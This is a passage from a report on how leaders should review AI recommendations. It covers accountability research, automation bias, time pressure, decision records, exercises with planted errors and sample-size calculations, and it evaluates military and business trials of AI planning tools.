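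Repeated pressure makes the problem worse. If a model has a 20% chance of giving way each time somebody objects without a new fact, it has a 67% chance of giving way within five objections. A leader who keeps arguing until the AI agrees will usually get the answer she wanted. When she has a doubt but no fact to support it, she would do better to ask the person who might have that fact.

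## Deciding under responsibility and time pressure

Once the challenge is over, one person has to choose, and may later have to explain the choice to a board, a court or an inquiry. Experiments suggest that this accountability makes her review the AI's advice carefully only under certain conditions. An AI recommendation can undermine those conditions because it gives her something to blame.

### When being answerable helps

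Psychologists distinguish between holding people accountable for how they made a decision (*process accountability*) and for how it turned out (*outcome accountability*). In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically only in fairly specific circumstances. People need to know, before they form a judgement, that they will have to answer for it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience also needs to be well informed, care about accuracy, ask how they reached the judgement and have a legitimate reason for asking.

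If any of these conditions is missing, decision-makers usually have an easier way to satisfy their audience than thinking carefully. A mayor who knows that the city council wants an evacuation can just order one. If she learns only after the flood that there will be an inquiry, she will look for arguments that defend what she did. And if the council will judge her only by the result, careful reasoning will do little to protect her from blame for bad luck.

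AI advice makes it even easier for officials to avoid thinking a decision through. If the mayor expects the council to accept "we followed the system" as an answer, she can defend following the AI before she has looked at the case. Some rules would encourage this. For example, if the city asks officials for written reasons only when they override the AI, those who want to avoid trouble will follow it, so the rule will increase reliance on both right and wrong advice. Asking for reasons whether they follow or override the AI removes this incentive but adds paperwork.

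*What is Human in Judgment?* cites research in which people consistently blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. A mayor who worries mainly about blame therefore has a reason to reject a correct recommendation to evacuate, even if she trusts the AI.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how accountability affects people's use of automated advice. Students flew a simulated flight with a computer aid that sometimes missed a problem or gave a wrong instruction, while other instruments showed the correct information. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer of these problems and followed fewer wrong instructions. Those who expected to answer for their speed didn't show the same improvement. An emergency agency that holds duty officers accountable only for response times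 should not expect this to make them check the AI's advice more carefully.

Professionals may react differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had tested airline pilots in a similar way in *Automation Bias* (1998), and telling the pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt personally accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots both check more and feel more responsible. Executives and commanders probably resemble the pilots more than the students, since they already know they are answerable, so the useful question for them is what they will have to explain and to whom.

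### Explanations that move responsibility to the AI

If people check AI advice because they feel responsible, an explanation could do harm by making the AI seem responsible instead. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked for this effect in an online experiment with 200 people (*Unveiling the hidden layer*, 2026). For each of 12 cars, participants judged whether it cost more or less than $15,000, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. About half of them also saw feature attributions. The model was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its inputs so that it was right about only half the cars.

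The researchers counted *harmful switches*, where a person gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and *helpful switches*, where the AI corrected a person's mistake. After the 12 cars, participants rated how well they understood the AI's reasoning, how competent it was and how responsible it was for the result. A statistical model then estimated how strongly participants' sense of understanding the AI was linked to harmful switches. In the table, a negative number means fewer harmful switches.

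| Link between feeling that the AI was transparent and harmful switches | Strength |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through more trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through giving the AI more responsibility | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

People who felt they understood the AI were somewhat better protected against its errors, but they also trusted it more and held it more responsible, and these two effects together outweighed the protection. On average, participants changed an answer for the worse about 1.0 times and for the better about 0.6 times, so when the AI was right half the time, their final answers were slightly worse than their first ones.

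The experiment is weaker evidence against explanations than it looks. The correlation between receiving explanations and making harmful switches was only 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. The larger numbers link harmful switches to what people felt, which Matschak and colleagues measured after the task. Someone who had followed the AI throughout might well say afterwards that the AI was responsible, so the behaviour could have produced the attitude. The stakes were also low, and no participant had to justify anything.

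Still, the mechanism is plausible. It fits the behavior of the executives who treated a recommendation as protection from blame, and it suggests that a leader should be suspicious of the relief she feels when an explanation seems complete. Matschak and colleagues propose several safeguards but tested none of them. One is an on-screen reminder that the final decision remains with the user, which seems the weakest because a chief executive already knows this. Another requires users to justify accepting the AI's reasons when doing so changes their first answer, which is closer to the conditions in Lerner and Tetlock's review.

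### Explanations that people would rather not see

Accountability for results can also make people avoid information. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's default predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. According to Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, 2,512 people took part online. Each chose whether to approve one or both of two loans. According to Chan's trial registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), some participants' pay did not depend on repayment, while others had a direct stake in it.

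The explanations could reveal that the AI marked borrowers down for being non-white or female. People who saw this were more likely to override the recommendation that would have made the most money. But people whose bonuses depended on repayment sought the AI's predictions and avoided its explanations. They avoided the explanations less when Chan presented them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details, so the effort of reading doesn't fully explain the avoidance. Participants seem to have avoided information that would have made the profitable choice uncomfortable.

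A leader may have a reason to avoid the explanation for an AI's advice. Suppose an AI ranks a company's factories for closure, and the chief executive's bonus depends on the savings. If the explanation showed that the ranking penalises factories with many older workers, she might have to reject the ranking. She can avoid this by never asking for the explanation, so making it available on request does little good. The company needs somebody with no stake in the savings to read it and report what it contains.

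In a second experiment, Chan's participants neglected explanations for a different reason. They undervalued explanations even when these would have complemented their private knowledge and improved their decisions, because they failed to think through what they would do after each possible explanation. In the Polish example, the chief executive knows about the lawsuit behind one year's loss, and she could use a feature attribution to work out how far to correct the forecast. To see the value of that in advance, she has to imagine how she would respond to each possible attribution. Asking leaders whether they want explanations is therefore a poor way to find out whether explanations would help them.

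Chan's participants played loan officers for an hour or less and risked only a bonus. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a more hopeful result from a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which working loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. But loan officers have many similar cases to learn from, and a leader encouraged in the same way before a single decision may not know what to criticize.

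### Cadets and senior officers

Military training might teach people to take responsibility for checking a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

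In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. These appear to be shares of all such rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets were clearly less likely to follow it: an estimated 8.3% did so, compared with 18.2% of the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

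The paper also reports that cadets and the public rejected right advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds, and concludes that training doesn't make people more willing to accept good advice. The counts don't support this well. The cadets had 516 rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right by design in about half of them, or roughly 258. The paper counts 229 rejections of right advice, which would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, the paper counts advice as followed only if the person switched answers. The cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, so many of the "rejections" were probably cadets keeping an answer that was already right.

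The cadets' reaction to the testing record is more useful to a leader. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. The public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). In the experiment, the record was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so considering it couldn't improve anyone's score. With a real system, considering the record should help, which is a good reason to show how and in what conditions the system has been tested next to its recommendation.

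The experiment is weak evidence that responsibility made the cadets careful, since nobody asked them to justify their answers. They were also better at the task than the public before any advice appeared (77% against 52% during practice), and they knew more about AI, partly because the researchers surveyed them in 2025 and the public in 2022. The experiment included no explanations. Its task also differs from strategic decisions, because a cadet can see the right answer by comparing a wing with a picture in a guide, while a general choosing between two campaigns has no such check.

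In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the armed forces draw future generals and admirals. In October 2023, the officers read descriptions of a military AI system and rated their trust in it. In this conjoint experiment, each description randomly combined features such as the system's precision, its purpose, how much control humans kept and who regulated it, so that researchers could estimate the influence of each feature.

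On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. Officers also trusted AI more if its purpose was non-lethal, humans kept some control, or international rules governed its use. Lushenko expected international rules to increase trust partly because broad oversight may help spread accountability for civilian deaths. If that is why the officers trusted the AI more, their extra trust doesn't indicate whether its advice is good.

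The officers in Lushenko's study read about a new AI-enabled technology that the army used in a large war. They had no recommendation to accept or reject, although Lushenko presents the study as being about strategic decisions. Their answers show what they would want to know about a system, particularly its precision, but not how they would respond to a plan under time pressure.

### What a shortage of time does

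People sometimes adopt an AI's answer without examining it, which Shaw and Nave of the Wharton business school call *cognitive surrender*. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), they studied it with puzzles that have an obvious but wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong one to others.

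In the first experiment, when the chatbot was wrong, people who consulted it followed it about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The table shows how many puzzles participants solved. "Regular users" are those who consulted the chatbot at least twice.

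| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Regular users, chatbot right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Regular users, chatbot wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

These figures give only a rough idea of how accurate an AI has to be to be worth using, because regular users chose to consult the chatbot and may differ from other people. Without a time limit, regular users would do better than people without the chatbot once it was right about 44% of the time. With 30 seconds, about 35% would be enough, because people do so badly on their own. Relying on an imperfect AI in a hurry can therefore be reasonable, provided that accepting a wrong answer from it does no more harm than reaching a wrong answer unaided.

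It is less certain that time pressure makes people worse at telling good advice from bad. The second experiment found no reliable change. When Shaw and Nave pooled all their experiments, people were more likely to surrender to wrong answers under time pressure, but the result was only just significant.

In the pooled figures, people who had 30 seconds and had consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer rejected that answer and found the right one only 6.2% of the time. Another 13.8% of the time, they replaced it with a different wrong answer. About two in three rejections therefore failed to produce the right answer, compared with roughly one in four across all the experiments. People in a hurry can notice that advice is wrong and still not find the right answer.

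Some of the worst failures under pressure occur when people reject a system's correct output. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own mistaken judgement.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned money for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They overrode 42.3% of the wrong AI answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% among participants without pay or feedback. They also followed right AI answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%). Few aids in this field both help people reject wrong advice and help them follow right advice. But the experiment combined pay with feedback, so we can't tell which one helped, and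 leaders seldom get such immediate feedback. Exercises are a natural place to provide it, because the people who run them know when the AI's advice was wrong.

### Ten minutes, two hours, two days

Before dropping any part of a review, a leader should ask exactly what she has to decide by the deadline. An AI may advise a mayor to decide on evacuation by 17:00, when only the buses have to leave the depot by then and the order to residents can wait until 18:00. Sending the buses does little harm, and she can call them back. Splitting the decision gives her an extra hour to review the evacuation order, which is hard to reverse.

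No experiment has compared whole review procedures of different lengths. The selection below is based on the time and effort each step takes and on the evidence for each step separately, so an organisation should treat it as a starting point for its own exercises.

| Time available | Steps to keep | Steps to drop |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | Write a one-line view. Ask for the recommendation and the fact it depends on most. Have somebody confirm that fact. Compare the advice with the rehearsed plan. | Long rationales, scenario tables, a second model |
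| Two hours | Also ask for options before a recommendation. Confirm two or three facts. Find the switch point. Ask the people who know things that aren't in the file. Request the strongest opposing case. | Repeated runs, new scenarios, a formal dissenter |
| Two days | Also collect independent written views. Develop a rival plan. Add a scenario that breaks the shared assumption. Repeat the neutral request. Give a dissenter the raw evidence. | Anything that could no longer change the choice |

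With ten minutes, the mayor might spend the first half-minute writing "evacuate, fairly sure" and the next two minutes reading the AI's recommendation and its main fact, that the harbour bridge will flood. While a colleague phones the engineer at the bridge, she can compare the recommendation with the city's rehearsed plan and decide which mistake would be worse, so she knows which way to lean if the engineer doesn't answer. If she rejects the AI's advice, the rehearsed plan gives her a sound alternative, which most people who overrode the chatbot in 30 seconds lacked.

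The shortest list keeps the one-line view, which takes only seconds, and drops the full rationale, which takes time to read. Checking the fact must stay, even if it is tempting to drop a step that depends on somebody else picking up the phone, because it is the only one of the four steps that brings in information neither the AI nor the mayor already has.

Two hours would be enough for the hospital director. Having two hours instead of ten minutes helps mainly because she can consult other people, such as the engineer who knows about the pharmacy server and the head nurse who knows who is on duty. They need time to find things out, so she should call them early and work through the AI's options while she waits.

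When there are two days to decide, as the company might have for Poland, the risk is instead that the staff can use the extra time to add material that makes the file thicker without making the choice clearer. A reasonable rule is to stop when nobody can name an unconfirmed fact that they could still check and that would change the decision. The leader should also work without the AI for part of the two days, so that she remembers the documents better than the people who used a chatbot throughout the task about contaminated water.

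### What law and policy ask for

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of this kind. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch.

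These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new start date is 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as judging people's creditworthiness or prioritising emergency calls, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

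Many of the decisions discussed here fall outside the Act's high-risk rules. A company that asks a chatbot whether to leave a market isn't using it for any purpose the Act lists as high-risk. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover the commander's planning software.

For armed forces, the closest equivalent is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to *What is Human in Judgment?*. Under the declaration, which isn't legally binding, states should train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its capabilities and limitations, can judge its output in context and are less prone to automation bias. A United Nations expert group on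 autonomous weapons went a little further in a provisional text of May 2025, which calls for measures to detect and correct automation bias as well as reduce it.

It is sensible to ask for training, and the West Point result is mildly encouraging. But a trained person can still approve a bad plan within seconds, and an organization can formally meet a human oversight rule just by giving someone the authority to reject the plan. An organization can tell whether a review took place only if someone can see what the leader did.

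### A record of the decision

Memory is a poor record of what a leader checked. In the study of airline pilots, many later described cockpit cues that they expected to have seen but that had never been there. They weren't necessarily lying. An inquiry that asks a leader six months later what she checked will get a similar mixture of memory and assumption, so she or her staff have to write down the checks as they review the advice.

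The record should show where her judgement could have differed from the AI's. This invented example continues the story of the ransomware attack.

| Entry | The hospital director's record |
|---|---|
| Decision and deadline | Which systems to disconnect, by 21:30 |
| View before the AI's advice | 20:40. Partial shutdown, fairly sure. Emergency care needs patient records. |
| AI advice | Partial shutdown. Model version, request, file and full answer attached. |
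| Facts confirmed | 21:05, engineer: the pharmacy server shares a network with billing. 21:20, head nurse: enough nurses on duty can use paper charts. |
| Facts unconfirmed | How far the attack has spread. Working estimate of a widespread attack: 40%. |
| Strongest objection | Engineer: if the backups are infected, a full shutdown would be much safer. |
| Decision and reason | 21:25. Keep emergency care connected, take intensive care offline. Cost is close to a full shutdown, but emergency care can continue. |
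| What would change it | Locked files at another clinic, or any sign of damage to the backups. Review at 22:30. |

The record takes a few minutes to write, and most entries are just a time and a sentence. A stranger can see from it that the director changed the AI's plan because of a fact about the pharmacy server, that she knew how uncertain the spread of the attack was, and that she heard the objection about the backups and went ahead anyway. If the backups turn out to be infected, the record won't and shouldn't protect her from criticism of that choice, but it will let critics argue about the judgement she actually made.

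The last entry also helps during the crisis. Locked files at a distant clinic would raise the chance of a widespread attack from 40% to about 67%, above the 56% at which a full shutdown becomes the better option. With this written down, a deputy who takes over at 22:00 knows what to watch for, and the director will find it harder to explain away locked files if they appear.

The director should write or dictate the reasons for her decision herself. An AI can attach the logs and fill in the times, but if it drafts the justification, the record reflects the AI's writing skill rather than her reasoning. The record should also include her exact request to the AI, because an auditor who sees only the answer can't tell whether she asked a neutral question or told the model what she wanted to hear.

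Process accountability depends on the record's readers as much as its writer. Baron and Hershey showed in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) that people rate the same decision as worse when they know it turned out badly. A board can reduce this bias by having one or two members assess the record before they learn how the attack ended. They should do this both for decisions that followed the AI's advice and for those that overrode it, including some that went well. If the board opens the file only after a disaster, leaders will soon learn to write in their own defence, starting by leaving out what they didn't know.

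## Testing whether the aids improve decisions

The hospital director's record shows what she did with the AI's advice, but not what she would have decided without the list of confirmed facts or the engineer's objection. To learn what difference each aid makes, an organisation has to watch people decide similar cases with and without it. Real crises are too rare and too dangerous for this, so the organisation should run the test in an exercise, where the organisers know which of the AI's recommendations are wrong.

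### An exercise with planted errors

For example, a city's emergency agency could use the following procedure to find out whether its AI tool should show a rationale, a provenance display or neither.

1. Decide which measure matters most, how many people will take part, and what result would make the agency drop an aid.
2. Collect cases with a known best answer that the model can't have met in training, such as the agency's own unpublished incidents.
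3. Plant errors in about a quarter of the cases.
4. Run the tool on every case and keep its recommendations and explanations.
5. Assign people at random to work without AI, with bare recommendations, or with recommendations and one aid.
6. Have everyone who gets advice write down an answer before seeing it and a final answer afterwards.

The easiest way to plant a realistic error is to change the file the tool reads rather than the tool itself. If the organisers replace this year's bridge survey with the one from 2019, the tool may well recommend the wrong evacuation route and justify it as fluently as usual. Participants need some way to discover the error, such as phoning a colleague who plays the bridge engineer.

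The planted errors should also be as hard to spot as the tool's own, because reviewers will catch absurd ones with or without an aid. In a 2025 Air Force experiment, AI tools wrote ten attack plans in about eight seconds, but some wouldn't have worked. The general who described the results in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) said the mistakes were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather.

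The agency should tell participants that some advice will be wrong, but not how much. If half of it is wrong, they will soon learn to distrust everything. If only one recommendation in 50 is wrong, the exercise will take far too long.

Here is what the results might look like, with invented figures, for decisions between two options.

| Condition | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
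|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | n/a | n/a | 62% |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| People with bare recommendations | 88% | 40% | 76% |
| With a rationale added | 94% | 28% | 77.5% |
| With a provenance display added | 88% | 52% | 79% |

"AI alone" requires no participants, because the organisers score the AI's recommendations as if nobody had reviewed them. This row shows the agency that its reviewers add only one percentage point to the AI's own accuracy. Without it, the agency might be satisfied that AI advice had raised its people's accuracy from 62% to 76%.

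The rationale makes reviewers more accurate overall, but it also leads them to accept more wrong advice. In 100 decisions, they reject good advice 4.5 fewer times and accept wrong advice three more times, so the rationale does more harm than good if accepting wrong advice is more than 1.5 times as bad as rejecting good advice. The provenance display helps reviewers catch more errors without rejecting more good advice, and the agency should keep it.

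### What to record

People's first answers help show whether an aid leads them to keep right answers or correct wrong ones. Suppose the people with bare recommendations faced 400 planted errors. In 220 cases their first answer was right, and they kept it 154 times. In the other 180 they had already made the same mistake as the AI, and they corrected it only six times. They therefore overrode 160 errors, or 40%.

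Raees and Papangelis describe a measure called relative self-reliance, the share of initially right answers that people keep when the AI is wrong. Here it is 154 out of 220, or 70%. The measure is useful, but it leaves out the 180 cases in which the person and the AI started with the same mistake, which is when a reviewer most needs help. An aid could raise relative self-reliance to 90% by making people stubborn, without helping in those 180 cases. The agency should therefore report the two groups of cases separately.

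Writing down a first answer is also a forcing step, so asking for one can itself improve the decisions being measured. One way to check for this is to have some participants skip the first answer and see whether their final decisions are worse.

Some important cases have no known answer, such as whether a company should leave a country. The organisers can still plant flaws in the file, for example an out-of-date lease or a report copied from another, and count how many each participant finds. Two assessors who don't know which aid the participant had can then separately score the rest of the process from her notes, so that the organisers can see how far the assessors agree.

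Asking people to rate the tool can't replace measuring how they behave when they use it. Researchers often do both, as in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. A participant who agrees with the AI on all 40 cases, including the ten with planted errors, may still give it top marks for trust. In experiments on AI advice, people have found a made-up argument more helpful than a real reasoning trace, and groups have given the lowest ratings to the version of a devil's advocate that helped them most. Ratings do help to explain why people skip an aid, but a log of how often they open it is better evidence of whether they use it.

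### How many people it takes

Suppose the agency hopes an aid will raise the share of overridden errors from 40% to 50%. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that if the aid really has this effect, the exercise has an 80% chance of detecting it. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two shares. The number of error trials (cases in which the AI's advice is wrong) that each group needs is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

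The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With 40% and 50%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 384. A slightly more exact version gives 387, so about 390 is a sensible target.

This would be enough if 390 different people each faced one error. If each person faces ten, the trials are not fully independent, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. With *m* error trials per person and a correlation *ρ* between them, the agency has to multiply the number by

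1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

For ten error trials per person and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 740 error trials, or 74 people. Comparing one aid with bare recommendations takes 148 people, and each further aid adds 74. If a quarter of the advice is wrong, each person has to work through 40 cases to see ten errors.

A smaller exercise is likely to miss a real improvement of this size. The number of different errors also matters, because 740 trials built from the same ten errors mainly show how the aid works on those ten.

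### What a body with twelve senior people can do

A ministry or company board may have only a dozen people who make such decisions. It should usually use a *crossover design*, in which everyone decides some cases with the aid and others without it. Comparing each person's decisions with and without the aid largely cancels out differences in carefulness between people. The table gives the smallest improvement that each of several designs would detect with 80% power. It assumes a baseline of 40% of errors overridden and the same correlation of 0.1.

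| Design | People | Error trials per person | Detectable rise from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate groups of six | 12 | 10 | to 73% |
| Crossover | 12 | 10 | to 64% |
| Crossover, with 24 staff added | 36 | 10 | to 54% |
| Crossover, repeated in six exercises | 12 | 60 | to 50% |
| Crossover, pooled across six bodies | 72 | 10 | to 50% |

These figures are slightly optimistic for groups as small as twelve, and they apply only if the aid helps everyone about equally. If it helps some people much more than others, repeating the exercise with the same twelve can't make up for having so few participants.

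The repeated exercises would be hard on senior people, who would each review 240 cases, or 20 hours of work at five minutes a case. Including staff as participants is easier, and they often do the first review anyway. But leaders may react differently from staff, as West Point cadets did from the general public, so the organisers should check that the twelve leaders' results at least show an effect in the same direction. Pooling requires several cities or ministries to use the same aid, cases and scoring, and to share results that may embarrass them.

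A crossover can also make an aid look less useful than it is, because someone who has spent an hour with a provenance display may keep asking how old each fact is after the display is gone. Half the participants should therefore start with the aid and half without it, and the two groups should swap sets of cases.

A test with twelve leaders is enough to identify an aid that hardly works. Suppose the display shows that a survey dates from 2019, and none of the twelve notices. If a quarter of leaders would notice the date, the chance of all twelve missing it is only 3%. The organisation can redesign that display without waiting for a larger trial.

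### The planning trial at Nellis

The US Air Force has come closer than most organisations to testing AI advice in the field. In September 2025, teams from six companies and one Air Force unit brought planning tools to an Air Force exercise at the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis in Las Vegas. Planners from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

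*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley), the Air Force's own account, reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%.

The 97% figure is for one of several tools, while the 48% figure is for the human planners in general. The colonel in charge also explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the company behind the tool had reorganised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written material into a form its software could use. In a real crisis someone would have to do that work first, and the reported planning times don't seem to include it.

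The planners were mostly trained in air operations, but the problems also involved the sea, space and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They had about 20 pages of briefing to absorb, worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks, and had an hour for problems that the organisers had designed to be stressful. The AI had the same briefing and retained all of it. The 48% is therefore a poor estimate of how experienced planners perform on work they know, though the comparison still has some value because real crises are also unfamiliar and stressful.

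The larger problem for anyone choosing review aids is that the figures compare people's plans with machines' plans. Neither figure covers plans that a person had reviewed and corrected, and the trial didn't compare reviewers who had explanations with reviewers who didn't. If 97% of a tool's options are viable, it would be useful to know how many of the other 3% an officer would catch. To observe 390 nonviable options in each group of reviewers without planting any, the Air Force would have to follow about 13,000 options per group.

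Henley instead reports that trust in the AI "steadily increased" during the exercise. A lieutenant found that some of the output amounted to "about 80% solutions" and said this increased her trust. Her trust may have been well placed, but the Air Force would need to know whether she identified what those solutions lacked.

Later exercises haven't filled the gap. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that after one in May 2026, a captain said his team could complete five or six tasks in the time one used to take. Analysis of the data was still under way when he said this. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes another, better-designed sprint, which compared baseline runs with runs that added the companies' tools, but gives no figures for decision quality.

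An Air Force psychologist told Dayton Daily News, in *Air Force advances AI tools*, that human-machine teams "will be able to outperform any person or machine working independently". The average result in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis doesn't support this prediction. The Air Force could test it at the next exercise by having planners review AI options that contain planted errors, with and without each aid. War on the Rocks proposes a larger version, in which the Pentagon would turn one headquarters into a testbed for staffs built around AI. Officers there could also practise planning with the AI switched off, to check whether they can still do it.

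### Scoring strategy in a simulation

Business simulations score every choice, which real strategy never does. A company can run the same simulated market twice, leaving it in one run and staying in the other, and compare the results.

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 language models on Back Bay Battery, a business-school exercise. Over eight periods, the player divides a research budget between a new battery technology and an established one that brings in about 80% of revenue at the start. The researchers disguised names in the interface so that the models couldn't recognise the exercise, and compared the models' results with past results from 249 MBA students.

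Models improved until early 2025, when OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest and several others also beat the students' average. But GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, all from mid-to-late 2025, scored below both the earlier models and the students. These newer models earned high profits from the old technology but invested too little in the new one. A company that replaced o3-mini with GPT-5 might have assumed that its strategic advice had improved too.

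Part of this result depends on how the researchers combined the outcomes. According to the project's web page, *BBB Benchmark*, the score gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology, each rescaled between its lowest and highest results. Suppose one player gets 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 on the three measures and another gets 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. The second player scores higher, 0.67 to 0.57. If profit counted for half and the other two measures for a quarter each, both players would score 0.65. An organisation that uses a simulation should therefore decide, before anyone plays, which weights match its own aims.

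*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave more recent models a harder test, in which AI agents ran an imaginary software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. The agents set prices, bought advertising and negotiated with large customers, but had to infer what customers wanted from sales records and social media. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ended above the starting amount, and none did so consistently over its three runs. Many others went bankrupt. Every model finished below a program that followed fixed rules and used no language model.

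Any organisation's exercise should include that last comparison. The emergency agency could add a row for its rehearsed plan, such as evacuating whenever the forecast flood passes a set height. If the plan does as well as the AI with a human reviewer, the agency has an option that is cheaper and easier to explain.

Neither benchmark shows whether explanations or scenarios help, because the models played alone. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, lists how best to combine human oversight and AI as an open question. An organisation could test this by having managers play the games with advice from the AI, giving some managers a rationale for the advice and others the case for each option. But a complete game produces only one final score, and luck affects it. In the start-up simulation, Chen and colleagues gave each source of chance its own random number generator,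 so two players can face the same luck even if they act differently. This reduces the number of players needed to detect a difference between the groups.

A high score in a simulation would still be limited evidence about real strategy. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) objects that simulations test performance against known payoffs, not foresight about outcomes that are really uncertain. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) points out that most such benchmarks have a single player, whereas executives have different roles and information. Simulations are better for comparing two aids under the same conditions than for predicting how well either will work in a boardroom.

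### How MIT Solve used its results

The experiment on written rationales used proposals from MIT Solve, which later used AI in its own screening. It received more than 2,900 applications in 2025. Screening them by hand would have taken over 190 hours, and MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that the AI tool halved that time.

The tool estimates how likely each application is to pass and sorts it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". Staff decide only the "To Review" group. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes how the organisation replaced the review of every recommendation in clear cases with a later check of a sample. Staff audited 80 automatic decisions and agreed with 70. In eight of the other ten, the AI had passed an application that people would have failed, which is less harmful than wrongly failing one. In the ninth, the human reviewers turned out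 to be wrong. In the tenth, the AI had wrongly failed an application, though staff thought it wouldn't have reached the semifinals.

Finding only one wrongful rejection is weak reassurance because the sample is small. MIT Solve doesn't say how many of the 80 applications were rejections. If 40 were, one mistake would be compatible with a true rate of wrongful rejection as high as 13%. At the pace implied by 190 hours for 2,900 applications, auditing 80 more would take only about five hours, and staff could spend that time entirely on rejections.

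The AI's reasons were less accurate than its verdicts. For 53% of the applications that both the AI and people had failed, staff thought at least one of the AI's reasons was wrong. They judged 63% of its written rationales clear and accurate enough to send to applicants. MIT Solve decided it wasn't ready to use the rationales in feedback, which seems right, since more than a third would have needed correction. Verdicts and explanations need separate accuracy scores.

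MIT Solve is also considering stricter cut-offs, because staff rejected most of the "To Review" group (between 59% and 73%, depending on the category) and only 3% of the group became semifinalists. A stricter cut-off would save more time but could exclude some applications that would have become semifinalists. MIT Solve could first test a new cut-off on last year's applications by counting how many semifinalists it would have excluded.

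### When to remove an aid and when to test again

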